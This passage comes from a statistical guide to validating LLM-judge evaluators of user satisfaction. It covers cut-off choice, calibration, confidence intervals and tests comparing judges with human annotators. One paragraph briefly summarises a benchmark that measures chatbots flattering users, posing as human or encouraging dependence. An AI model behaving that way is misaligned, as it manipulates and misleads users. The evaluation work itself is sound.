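Suppose a person needs three minutes to read a flagged reply, and a missed complaint later takes a support agent 30 minutes. A catch saves 27 minutes and a false alarm wastes three, so k is 9 and the evaluator should flag scores up to 4. The estimate can be rough, because any k between 5 and 23 gives the same cut-off.

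Maximising Youden's J implies a cost ratio between misses and false alarms, as Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. At a base rate of p, one miss counts as much as (1 − p)/p false alarms. For the invented table, that is 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. Flagging the 4s is worthwhile once a miss counts as more than 5 false alarms, so J is slightly higher in the last row.

Collot and colleagues favour J because it does not depend on the base rate, but the trade-off it implies between misses and false alarms does. If the base rate fell to 5% and the error rates stayed the same, maximising J would still mean flagging scores up to 4, but each additional catch would come with about 18 false alarms instead of five. That may be fine if someone only glances at each flagged reply. Smits likewise accepts J for medical screening where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, but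 objects to using it by default.

Medical researchers get very different cut-offs from the same test depending on the purpose. Zerenner, Manohar and colleagues (2026), in *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, analysed 1,094 people's scores on a 30-point cognition test. For identifying dementia, J gave a cut-off of 23 or lower, while prevalence matching gave 17 or lower. Prevalence matching sets the cut-off so that the share of people flagged equals the share who have the condition, which roughly balances misses and false alarms.

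Prevalence matching suits a researcher who wants to know how common a condition is, but it can miss many individual cases. When the researchers used it to find people with impairment in at least two areas of cognition, it caught 49.7% of them, compared with 74.7% for J. In the invented table, flagging scores up to 3 comes closest to matching, with 68 flags for 80 dissatisfied turns. (A team that needs only the overall rate can also correct it afterwards.)

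### Finer scores and the curves they allow

With whole-number scores, the team has to flag all 192 replies that scored 4 or none of them. If its reviewers can read 100 replies, flagging scores up to 3 gives them 68, and including the 4s gives them 260. Finer scores would let the team choose a cut-off between these two.

A team can get finer scores from a language model judge by using the probability the model assigns to each possible score before it outputs one. Suppose the judge gives one reply a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives another reply 40%, 50% and 10%. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.2 and 3.7. If the model's provider does not reveal these probabilities, the team can run the judge several times on each reply and average the scores, at several times the cost.

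*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) compared the judge's most probable answer with its expected score on 223 conversations that people had rated for satisfaction from 1 to 4. Using the expected score reduced the root mean squared error from 1.186 to 0.901, but raised the correlation with the ratings only from 0.106 to 0.143. Most of the reduction in error therefore probably came from making scores less extreme, which lowers squared error even if the judge is no better at telling conversations apart.

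Finer scores help a cut-off only if they separate turns that used to be tied. Suppose, as a further invented example, that 60 of the 192 turns scored 4 have an expected score below 3.9, and that 18 of those 60 are dissatisfied. Flagging these 60 turns along with the lower-scored ones catches 56 dissatisfied turns and raises 72 false alarms. F1 is then 0.54 and J is 0.53, both better than with any whole-number cut-off. Recall is 70%, compared with about 58% if turns were chosen at random from the 4s with the same number of false alarms.

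A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-dissatisfied rate at every possible cut-off. For the whole-number scores, it passes through 20% recall at a false-dissatisfied rate of 1%, 47.5% at 7% and 87.5% at 45%. Random flagging would follow the diagonal, and J is the height of the curve above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen dissatisfied turn has a lower score than a randomly chosen satisfied one, counting ties as half. It is 0.79 here, compared with 0.5 for chance. Smits recommends measuring this area while a test is in development, before anyone needs a cut-off.

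The ROC curve doesn't change with the base rate, so it can look good even when most flags are wrong. A precision-recall curve shows that problem. At a recall of 87.5%, the invented evaluator's precision is 26.9% with the 16% base rate and would be about 9% with a 5% base rate. The precision-recall curve is more useful for a team whose staff will read the flags, as long as it is computed on turns with a realistic base rate.

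### Shifting the average

Calibration changes the scores themselves. The simplest version subtracts the average evaluator score from the average human rating, adds the difference to every evaluator score, then rounds to a whole number and keeps the result between 1 and 5. In the invented table, the averages are 4.30 for the evaluator and 4.26 for the human ratings, so the shift is about −0.04 and rounding removes it. When the original scores are whole numbers, this method changes nothing unless the averages differ by at least half a point. For the version of the evaluator that scored everything one point too low, the shift is 0.96, so adding it and rounding restores the original scores.

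A slightly richer version also matches the spread:

calibrated score = human average + (human standard deviation / evaluator standard deviation) × (score − evaluator average)

Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, fitted this formula on just 32 conversations between strangers who had rated how well they got on, then applied it to 200 phone-style calls about flight bookings. The average distance between judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29, so the judges now used much the same scale. But they were still bad at telling which of two calls had gone better. On task success, no judge beat a rule that preferred the shorter call. That rule matched the human majority 65% of the time, while people agreed with one another 84% of the time.

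### Matching the whole distribution

Distribution matching replaces each score with the human rating at the same percentile. If the lowest 10% of an evaluator's scores are 4s and the lowest 10% of human ratings are 3s or below, those 4s become 3s or below. Unlike shifting every score by the same amount, this method can correct an evaluator that gives most replies one of two scores.

Tied scores need careful handling on a five-point scale. In the invented table, 52% of the evaluator's scores are 4 or lower, but only 50% of the human ratings are. If the program uses the top of each group of tied scores as its percentile, a 4 is at the 52nd percentile, which corresponds to a human rating of 5. All 192 of the evaluator's 4s would then become 5s, and the mean absolute error would rise from 0.512 to 0.616. Using the middle of each group instead leaves every score unchanged, which is the right result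 for an evaluator that already uses the scale much as users do.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) is the best broad test. It compared 17 calibration methods on five sets of 1 to 5 ratings and tested each on a held-out 30%. Distribution matching ranked first overall and cut the median absolute error by about 31%, to 0.53. Using the judge's full set of answer probabilities instead of a single score did not change that error. Stopping after 200 rated examples gave an error only 5% to 6% higher than the lowest in the same run, so calibration needed few labels. No method worked well on the dataset whose scoring criteria changed from item to item, so a team with very different kinds of task should probably calibrate each kind separately.

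The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration, because a map that never lowers a higher score below a lower one cannot change the order of the replies. If a single such map is used for all turns, applying cut-off 3/4 to the calibrated scores flags the same turns as some cut-off on the original scores. Zerenner and colleagues likewise describe prevalence matching as conceptually equivalent to distribution matching. A team that needs only labels can therefore skip the map and choose a cut-off by how much each kind of error matters. Calibration is useful when people will read the scores as points on the scale.

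### Calibrating each user separately

The equivalence does not hold when each user has their own map, because the same original score can then lead to different labels for different users. Wang and colleagues calibrated their evaluator for each user in two ways. Mean shift adjusts the scores of a user's turns in one kind of task so that their average matches the average rating the user gave in other tasks. Distribution matching ranks the same turns by score and assigns ratings in the proportions the user gave before. If a user's past ratings were 10% 3s, 40% 4s and 50% 5s, the lowest of ten new turns gets a 3, the next four get 4s and the top five get 5s.

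They tested both methods on 1,594 turns from 20 users, with three language models as the judge. Every version used the memory of the user's earlier ratings.

| Judge model | Measure | Uncalibrated | Mean shift | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Quadratic kappa | 0.281 | 0.339 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dissatisfied F1 | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.405 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Quadratic kappa | 0.308 | 0.376 | 0.397 |
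| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Dissatisfied F1 | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.412 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Quadratic kappa | 0.339 | 0.397 | 0.420 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Dissatisfied F1 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.416 |

Calibration raised kappa by 0.06 to 0.09 for all three models, but it clearly raised F1 only for the smallest. For the other two, the changes in F1 ranged from −0.005 to 0.017, which could easily be due to chance with 20 users.

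For Qwen3-8B, calibration raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to about 0.37. A single calibration map for all users is unlikely to have produced this gain, so it must come mostly from adjusting to each user. Memory mattered far more than calibration. Without memory, the uncalibrated judge had a kappa of 0.071 and an F1 of 0.046.

Distribution matching by user gives each user about the same share of low scores as in the past, however good or bad the new replies are. This is a serious drawback for monitoring, because if an update made the assistant worse for everyone, recalibrating on the new scores would hide the decline. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume past ratings are a useful reference for future ones. When they compare new assistants, they first fix the map on a reference set of turns, so that a worse assistant still gets lower scores. A team monitoring its own assistant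 should do the same.

### Learning the map from paired ratings

Matching averages or distributions ignores which human rating belongs to which turn, so even an evaluator that scores at random can match the human distribution perfectly. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) therefore treats the average, the individual scores and the distribution as three separate targets. An evaluator that always predicts the average human rating matches only the average.

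The simplest map learned from the pairs is a regression line that predicts the human rating from the evaluator's score. Its slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations, which for the invented table is 0.567 × 1.126, or 0.64. An evaluator score of 3 becomes 3.43 and a 4 becomes 4.07, so the labels stay the same after rounding. But if the correlation were only 0.30, which is closer to what satisfaction judges achieve on users' own ratings, a 3 would become 3.82 and round up to 4. The average squared error would fall, but the evaluator would no longer flag anything it scored 3.

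The team can get around this by choosing a new cut-off for the regression's predictions or by predicting the probability of dissatisfaction instead of the rating. Platt scaling does the second by fitting a logistic regression to the scores. The team can then set the cut-off directly from how bad it considers a miss relative to a false alarm. If it considers a miss as bad as nine false alarms, it flags every turn with a probability above 1 in 10. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a related model that predicts the probability of each human rating and can include suspected causes of disagreement as inputs.

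More flexible calibration maps need more ratings. Morandi compared a straight-line correction with a small neural network on scores distorted in a known way, using GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones. With 100 rated examples, their average errors were statistically tied and the line reproduced the distribution better. With 1,500, the network had the lower average error (0.320 versus 0.359). No straight line could remove the distortion, so the comparison probably favors the network. Most teams have a few hundred tuning ratings, so a line or a logistic regression seems the sensible choice.

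#### LLM-Rubric

Hashemi and colleagues built an early learned map for satisfaction, first published in 2024. They asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each conversation, one about overall satisfaction and eight about details such as conciseness and citations. A small neural network used the probabilities of all the answers to predict a particular person's satisfaction rating. Some of its weights were shared by all raters and others were specific to each rater. They trained it on 741 ratings of synthetic conversations and tested it on 223 real conversations that the users themselves had rated.

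| Method | Root mean squared error | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every conversation | 0.82 | none |
| Model's expected satisfaction score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Calibrated, satisfaction question only | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Calibrated, all nine questions | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The most important comparison is with the constant prediction, which is always the average. The uncalibrated score did worse than the constant prediction every time, and calibrating that score alone did barely better. The large improvement came with the eight extra questions. This makes sense, because rescaling one weak score adds no information about the conversation.

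The size of the improvement is doubtful, however. On the synthetic conversations, the constant prediction also had an error of 0.82, which should be close to the standard deviation of the ratings. LLM-Rubric's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.401, so their error should be at least 0.82 × √(1 − 0.401²), or about 0.75, but the published error is 0.396. The correlation and the error can both be right only if they summarise the ratings in different ways. The correlations are the more cautious evidence, and they show a clear but moderate gain.

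### Why the chosen cut-off looks too good

Choosing a cut-off on the same ratings used to measure the evaluator's performance makes the evaluator look better than it is, just as picking the best of several prompts does. If a few dissatisfied turns happen to fall just on the flagged side of a cut-off, the search will tend to pick that cut-off, and those turns will then raise its measured recall.

Medical researchers have studied this bias, for example in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (2008), but mostly with simulated test scores. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) used real scores on a nine-question depression questionnaire, pooled from 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes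 and chose the cut-off with the highest J in each sample.

| People in each sample | Range of chosen cut-offs | Average overstatement of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | not given here | 4.9 points |
| 500 | not given here | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

The best cut-off for the whole population was 8, but it was the best cut-off in only 17% of the samples of 100 people. When the researchers fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, the average error in recall was under one point at every sample size, so the bias came from searching for the best cut-off in each sample and not from small sample size alone.

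A five-point evaluator has only four cut-offs to search, so picking the best one should bias J less than it would with finer scores, which offer many more. In the invented table, J is 0.019 higher for flagging scores up to 4 than for flagging scores up to 3, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.06, so the order would reverse in more than a third of new samples of this size. Reporting the higher of the two values would overstate J by about 0.016 on average. Each further search, over prompts or calibration methods, adds to the bias.

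### Freezing the choices before the final check

The team should settle everything on the tuning set, including the model, prompt, calibration map and cut-off, and freeze it before the single held-out run. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) follows this order. It fits a regression and then a distribution map on a calibration set, and applies both unchanged to the test items.

The team may still choose a poor cut-off from the tuning set, but the held-out figures will then give an unbiased estimate of how that cut-off performs. To see how stable the choice is, the team can resample its tuning conversations many times and repeat the search each time. If the selected cut-off keeps changing, one based on the consequences of each type of error is safer than the one with the highest J or F1.

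Levis and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at every cut-off so that readers who weigh the errors differently can choose their own. A team can do this with its held-out ratings too, as long as it names its chosen cut-off beforehand and keeps the result at that cut-off as the main one, even if a neighbouring cut-off turns out better.

The frozen settings are valid only while the evaluator and the human raters score as they did during tuning. If the provider updates the judge model, a score of 4 may no longer indicate the same level of satisfaction, so the team has to repeat the tuning and check the new version on ratings not used before.

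## Deciding whether the agreement is good enough

After the single held-out run, the team has to decide whether the results are good enough to use the evaluator. In the invented table, the results include a recall of 47.5%, a false-dissatisfied rate of 7.1% and a kappa of 0.430 on the labels. Whether such figures are good enough depends partly on how well people do the same task, but mostly on what the team will do with the labels. There is no universal standard. The held-out set may also be too small to give a clear answer.

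### How far off the measured figures could be

The recall of 47.5% comes from only 80 dissatisfied turns. A Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result. For a rate p measured on n cases, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a recall of 0.475 on 80 turns, this gives 0.476 ± 0.107, or about 37% to 58%. The corresponding interval for the false-satisfied rate is 42% to 63%. The false-dissatisfied rate, 30 out of 420, has a much narrower interval of 5% to 10%.

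The simpler interval used to plan the sample size is almost the same here, but it fails when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an evaluator caught all of 20 dissatisfied turns, the simple interval would have zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

For statistics such as kappa and F1, the bootstrap is easier. A program draws 500 turns at random from the 500, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some turns appear several times and others not at all. It calculates kappa on this sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. For the invented table's kappa of 0.430, it runs from about 0.32 to 0.54.

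### Many turns from the same user

These intervals assume that every turn is independent evidence, which is rarely true. If an evaluator misunderstands what one user likes, it will probably make the same mistake on many of that user's turns. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × within-user correlation

Here m is the number of turns per user, and the correlation measures how similar two turns from the same user are in the quantity the team is estimating. Participants in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues rated about 70 turns each. If the correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 69 × 0.1, or 7.9. The 8,060 turns would then provide as much information as about 1,020 independent ones, and the true margins would be 2.8 times as wide as those from the simple formula.

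The effect on the false-satisfied rate is smaller, because only dissatisfied turns count towards it and each user had about 11 of those. With the same correlation, the design effect is 2. If seven users had supplied the 500 invented turns, the 80 dissatisfied turns would give about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval for recall would widen to 33–63%.

A bootstrap can account for this without estimating the correlation. It draws whole users instead of turns and keeps all the turns of each user it draws. The right unit, users or conversations, is the same as for the held-out split. The method needs at least several dozen users, because with only seven the interval would probably be too narrow.

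In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked an LLM judge on 892 yes-or-no questions about 135 formulas. Because many questions concerned the same formula, they resampled formulas rather than questions.

### Comparing two evaluators on the same turns

Suppose a second evaluator catches 48 of the 80 dissatisfied turns, and the first catches 38. Their intervals for recall, 49% to 70% and 37% to 58%, overlap, but that doesn't show that the evaluators are equally good. Both scored the same turns, so the turns that both caught or both missed don't help determine which is better. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the turns that one caught and the other missed.

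| | Evaluators mostly catch the same turns | Evaluators often catch different turns |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 36 | 23 |
| Only the first catches | 2 | 15 |
| Only the second catches | 12 | 25 |
| Neither catches | 30 | 17 |
| Difference in recall | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 4 to 21 points | −3 to 28 points |

If the evaluators were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right on a turn where they differ. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. The second evaluator is therefore clearly better in the first column but not in the second, even though each evaluator's recall is the same in both columns.

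The team needs to make the same comparison for false alarms, since the second evaluator may catch more only because it flags more turns. McNemar's test also assumes that turns are independent. When users contributed many turns each, the team can bootstrap by resampling users with replacement, calculate both evaluators' rates on each sample, and use the differences to form a confidence interval.

### Verbal bands and fixed thresholds

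Many researchers interpret kappa with a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch introduced these labels to discuss one example, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

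Klaus Krippendorff recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. These thresholds go back to a 1969 study of television violence, whose researchers used them to decide which human-coded variables to report. They concern the reliability of data coded by people. Krippendorff says the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

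Neither scale accounts for the base rate. The table below shows what a kappa of 0.6 on the labels implies for an evaluator that flags the same share of turns as users are dissatisfied with.

| Base rate | False-satisfied rate | False-dissatisfied rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 16% | 34% | 6.4% | 89% |
| 5% | 38% | 2.0% | 96% |

All three evaluators have the same kappa, but a team that can tolerate missing a quarter of dissatisfied users would accept only the one in the first row.

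The verbal label also depends on the choice of statistic, so a team that chose its statistic after seeing the results could get nearly any label it wanted. On the full scale, the invented evaluator's agreement is "fair" by unweighted kappa (0.295) and "moderate" by quadratically weighted kappa (0.562). On the labels, it is "moderate" by kappa (0.430), "substantial" by prevalence-adjusted kappa (0.712) and "almost perfect" by Gwet's AC1 (0.807, or 0.81 rounded). *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because one label dominates its validation sets, and reports prevalence-adjusted kappa, Gwet's AC1 and raw agreement instead.

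Fixed thresholds would also rule out almost every evaluator of users' own satisfaction. The best weighted kappas that Wang and colleagues report are around 0.4. Such weak agreement may still be enough to choose which replies a person should read first.

### Comparing the evaluator with people

A team can compare how well the evaluator agrees with human raters to how well the raters agree with each other on the same items. Unlike a fixed threshold, this accounts for the difficulty of the task. Huang and colleagues had five experts check three kinds of judgment on 135 items each: whether a formula written from memory matched a published one, whether a proposed formula was scientifically valid, and how much of a hidden formula it recovered.

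| Judgment | Judge's kappa with the experts' combined label | Kappa between pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a published formula | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Scientific validity | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Recovery of a hidden formula (quadratic weights) | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |

The researchers conclude that the judge is about as reliable as the experts, because its kappa is each time within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. That test is lenient, since the pair who agree least set the lower limit. For scientific validity, the judge only just reaches that limit and is below the experts' average of 0.87. The comparison also favours the judge because it is scored against a combined label. Its kappas with individual experts are a fairer test, and at 0.66 to 0.88 they are still reasonably good.

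*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether chatbots flatter users, pose as human or encourage dependence. An LLM judge decides whether each reply breaks a rule. Six annotators worked in pairs on 90 replies. The judge agreed with individual annotators at a kappa of 0.71, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.76. These figures are comparable because both measure agreement with a single annotator. The judge seems to agree with people nearly as well as they agree with each other, though 90 replies are too few to rule out a larger gap.

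A second study by the same team, with 20 new replies for each of nine rules, shows that a pooled figure can hide large differences between rules. Overall, the judge reached 0.65 and the annotators 0.73. On flattery, the judge reached only 0.44 and the annotators 0.76. On tricks that prolong a conversation, the figures were 0.66 and 0.90. The samples are small, but gaps this large are a good reason to check each kind of case separately. A satisfaction evaluator might likewise agree with people on booking tasks but not on gift advice.

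The judge did better than the annotators on whether a chatbot was deliberately imitating human speech, with a kappa of 0.65 against 0.47. This is less impressive than it looks, because the annotators had no clear shared idea of what broke the rule. If two annotators labelled at random, their kappa would be about zero, and an evaluator no better than chance would match it. A report should therefore give both figures rather than just say that the evaluator "matches human agreement".

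When the reference is the user's own rating, the team can instead ask annotators to predict that rating from the transcript, then compare how closely the annotators and the evaluator each match it.

### The z-score test in *Judge's Verdict*

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, turned the comparison with people into a pass-or-fail test. Three annotators and 54 LLM judges scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, with a correct answer to compare against. A judge first had to correlate at 0.80 or more with the annotators' average, which 36 judges did. The researchers then calculated the judge's average kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the kappas between annotators:

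z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between annotators) / standard deviation of the kappas between annotators

A judge counts as "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent. The other nine failed, although they had met the standard for correlation.

The main weakness is the standard deviation, which comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of annotators. If these were 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, their mean would be 0.50 and their standard deviation 0.16, so a judge with a kappa of 0.35 would pass with a z of −0.9. If they were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with a kappa of 0.785 would fail with a z of −1.8. The test is easiest to pass when agreement varies widely between pairs of annotators. It also ignores sampling error, so it treats a z based on 50 answers the same as one based on 2,000.

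The limit of 1 is a choice too. Eighteen judges pass with a limit of 0.5, 27 with a limit of 1 and 33 with a limit of 1.96. The published z-scores also don't fit the published formula. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801, but a judge with a kappa of 0.780 received a z of −0.04, which implies an average of about 0.78. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes with the judge in the group, but their formula uses only pairs of humans. With an average of 0.801, several of the lower-scoring judges that passed would probably have failed.

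It is also unclear whether being super-consistent is good. Han and colleagues suggest that such judges may be more reliable than individual people, or may miss subtleties that cause people to disagree, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The test would transfer poorly to satisfaction because the annotators and judges had a correct answer to compare against, and a satisfaction evaluator has none. Few if any evaluators of users' own satisfaction would pass the first step, since their correlations are far below 0.80.

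### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a team would lose anything by using an LLM judge instead of hiring another annotator. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the test then proceeds as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts as a success for both.
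2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

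Suppose three annotators rate a reply 4, 4 and 2, and the judge scores it 4. When the test leaves out the third annotator, the judge matches the other two exactly and wins the item. When it leaves out the first, the judge and that annotator have the same score, so they tie.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. On eight of them, at least one model passed with a plain prompt. None passed on the other two, MT-Bench, where people compare two conversations, and SummEval, where they rate summaries. Adding four scored examples to the prompt let some models pass on SummEval. The models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. An advantage of the test is that it compares the judge with individual people and accounts for sampling error.

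The result depends heavily on the margin. Suppose that on 100 items the judge is strictly closer to the other annotators on 15, the left-out annotator is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 80% and the annotator 85%. The judge does not win with a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.20), but it does with a margin of 0.2 (p = 0.007). In the experiments, nearly every model failed with margins below 0.05 and passed with margins above 0.3. Partly because experts cost more, Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, which gives the judge the most leeway where the human labels are best.

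A second problem matters more for satisfaction, where most labels are the same. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass on one part of SummEval, because 89% of the human scores there were 5s. Suppose three annotators agree on all 500 turns in a satisfaction test and label 80 of them dissatisfied. A program that labels every turn satisfied ties with each annotator on 420 turns and loses on 80, a shortfall of 16 points. With a margin of 0.2, or 20 points, it passes. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the items so that each label counts equally. The shortfall would then be 50 points, and the program would fail. A team testing a satisfaction evaluator should always use this weighted version.

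Weak annotators can also make a judge look good, and the test can't prevent a team from choosing them. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the agreement between annotators and to use a smaller margin if it is low.

One variant of the test treats one person's labels as correct and checks whether the evaluator or the other annotators come closer to them. This suits users' own ratings, because the test then shows whether the evaluator predicts a user's satisfaction about as well as an outside annotator would.

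#### When different people label different items

The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a bootstrap that works without records of who gave which label. Each round resamples the items, draws at least three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's label. It then calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The judge passes if the replacement clearly does not lower alpha by more than a set margin. With three labels per item, the default margin is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha).

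Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. About 100 items were often enough.

The new test handles one-sided labels better. In the example with three annotators who always agree, alpha is 1 and the margin is zero, so the program that labels everything satisfied fails. But the margin grows as human agreement falls, from 0.02 when alpha is 0.80 to 0.08 when alpha is 0.20. In the second case, a judge could lower alpha by 40% and still pass. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and a stricter minimum seems sensible.

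A judge that passes either test is an acceptable substitute for one more annotator, but either one may still miss too many dissatisfied users for a particular purpose.

### Repeatability and other weak evidence

Consistency alone cannot show that an evaluator is accurate, because a program that scores every reply 4 is perfectly consistent. Teams sometimes still present an evaluator's consistency as evidence that it works.

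Real judges can also be consistent and wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92%. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average ratings from nine people, at 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. The people agreed almost perfectly with one another, so inconsistent human ratings cannot explain the low correlations. LLaMA, the more consistent judge, agreed less with people and scored answers 23 points too high on average.

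Both judges are old and small, and the answers came from an even weaker model, so these correlations don't describe current judges. The published intervals, 0.15 to 0.41 for LLaMA and 0.18 to 0.49 for Qwen, are probably too narrow, because each question had three answers and Tiwari resampled answers rather than questions.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar problem in a much larger study of 21 judges, including several released in 2026. The judges chose the better of two replies, and the researchers swapped the order to test for position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges tested for it, but it chose the reply in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one position about 63% of the time. An evaluator that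 scores one reply at a time doesn't have this bias, but it could favour long or apologetic replies just as consistently.

Raw agreement is weak evidence too. On MT-Bench, the judges' kappas were 34 to 41 percentage points below their exact agreement with people. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact agreement of 84.9% but a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it. If the three possible verdicts (first reply, second reply or tie) were equally common, correcting 84.9% for chance would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because exact agreement was calculated without the items that people had called ties.

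The same study gives further evidence that a judge needs checking on each task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether answers are correct. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks.

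Consistency is still worth measuring because it shows whether averaging several runs could help. If an evaluator is consistent across runs but disagrees with users, averaging more runs won't improve the agreement.

### Setting tolerable error rates in advance

The most defensible rule sets error limits based on how the labels will be used. Before the held-out run, the team writes down the highest false-satisfied and false-dissatisfied rates it can accept. It accepts the evaluator only if the upper end of each rate's 95% interval is below its limit.

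The limits on the evaluator's error rates should depend on what would happen without it and on the consequences of its errors. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 replies a day, of which 1,600 disappoint users, and the team learns of problems only from the 40% of dissatisfied users who complain. An evaluator that misses more than 60% of dissatisfied users would find fewer problems than the complaints do, so the limit for the false-satisfied rate is 60%. If reviewers have time to read 1,000 false alarms a day, the limit for the false-dissatisfied rate is 1,000 out of the 8,400 replies that don't disappoint users, or about 12%.

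| | Limit | Measured rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-satisfied rate | 60% | 52.5% | 42% to 63% | Not established |
| False-dissatisfied rate | 12% | 7.1% | 5% to 10% | Met |

The hypothetical evaluator's measured rates meet both limits, but the interval for its false-satisfied rate extends past the 60% limit. The evaluator might therefore be worse than relying on complaints, so the team should not accept it yet. The team also hasn't shown that the evaluator is inadequate, because that would require the whole interval to be above the limit. If the limit were 40%, the same result would be a clear failure.

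The team needs more ratings if the result is unclear. If the true false-satisfied rate is 52.5%, about 350 dissatisfied turns are needed for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below 60%. With 16% of turns dissatisfied, that requires about 2,200 random ratings, and more if many come from the same users. The team should choose the new sample size in advance, because adding a few ratings at a time and stopping as soon as the evaluator passes would make a false pass more likely.

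The team doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if it requires both rates to pass, because an inadequate evaluator would have to pass by chance on every limit it truly exceeds. The team does need a correction if it tests several evaluators and accepts any that passes. Kinds of conversation that matter more than others need their own limits and enough ratings to check them.

The limits must stay fixed once the results are known. If an evaluator fails, the comparison with human annotators helps the team decide what to do next. If annotators reading the same transcripts catch many more dissatisfied users, the evaluator is missing evidence in the transcripts, and a better prompt or model may find it. If annotators do no better, the evaluator probably needs information from outside the transcript, such as the user's earlier ratings, or the team has to find another way to learn who was dissatisfied.

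## Estimating satisfaction rates from the evaluator's labels

Some teams only want to know what share of replies disappoint users. They can run the evaluator on thousands of replies and count the flags, but the share it flags is a biased estimate of the true share, even when its agreement with people is fair. A team can correct the bias if it knows the evaluator's error rates on those replies.

### Why the flagged share is biased

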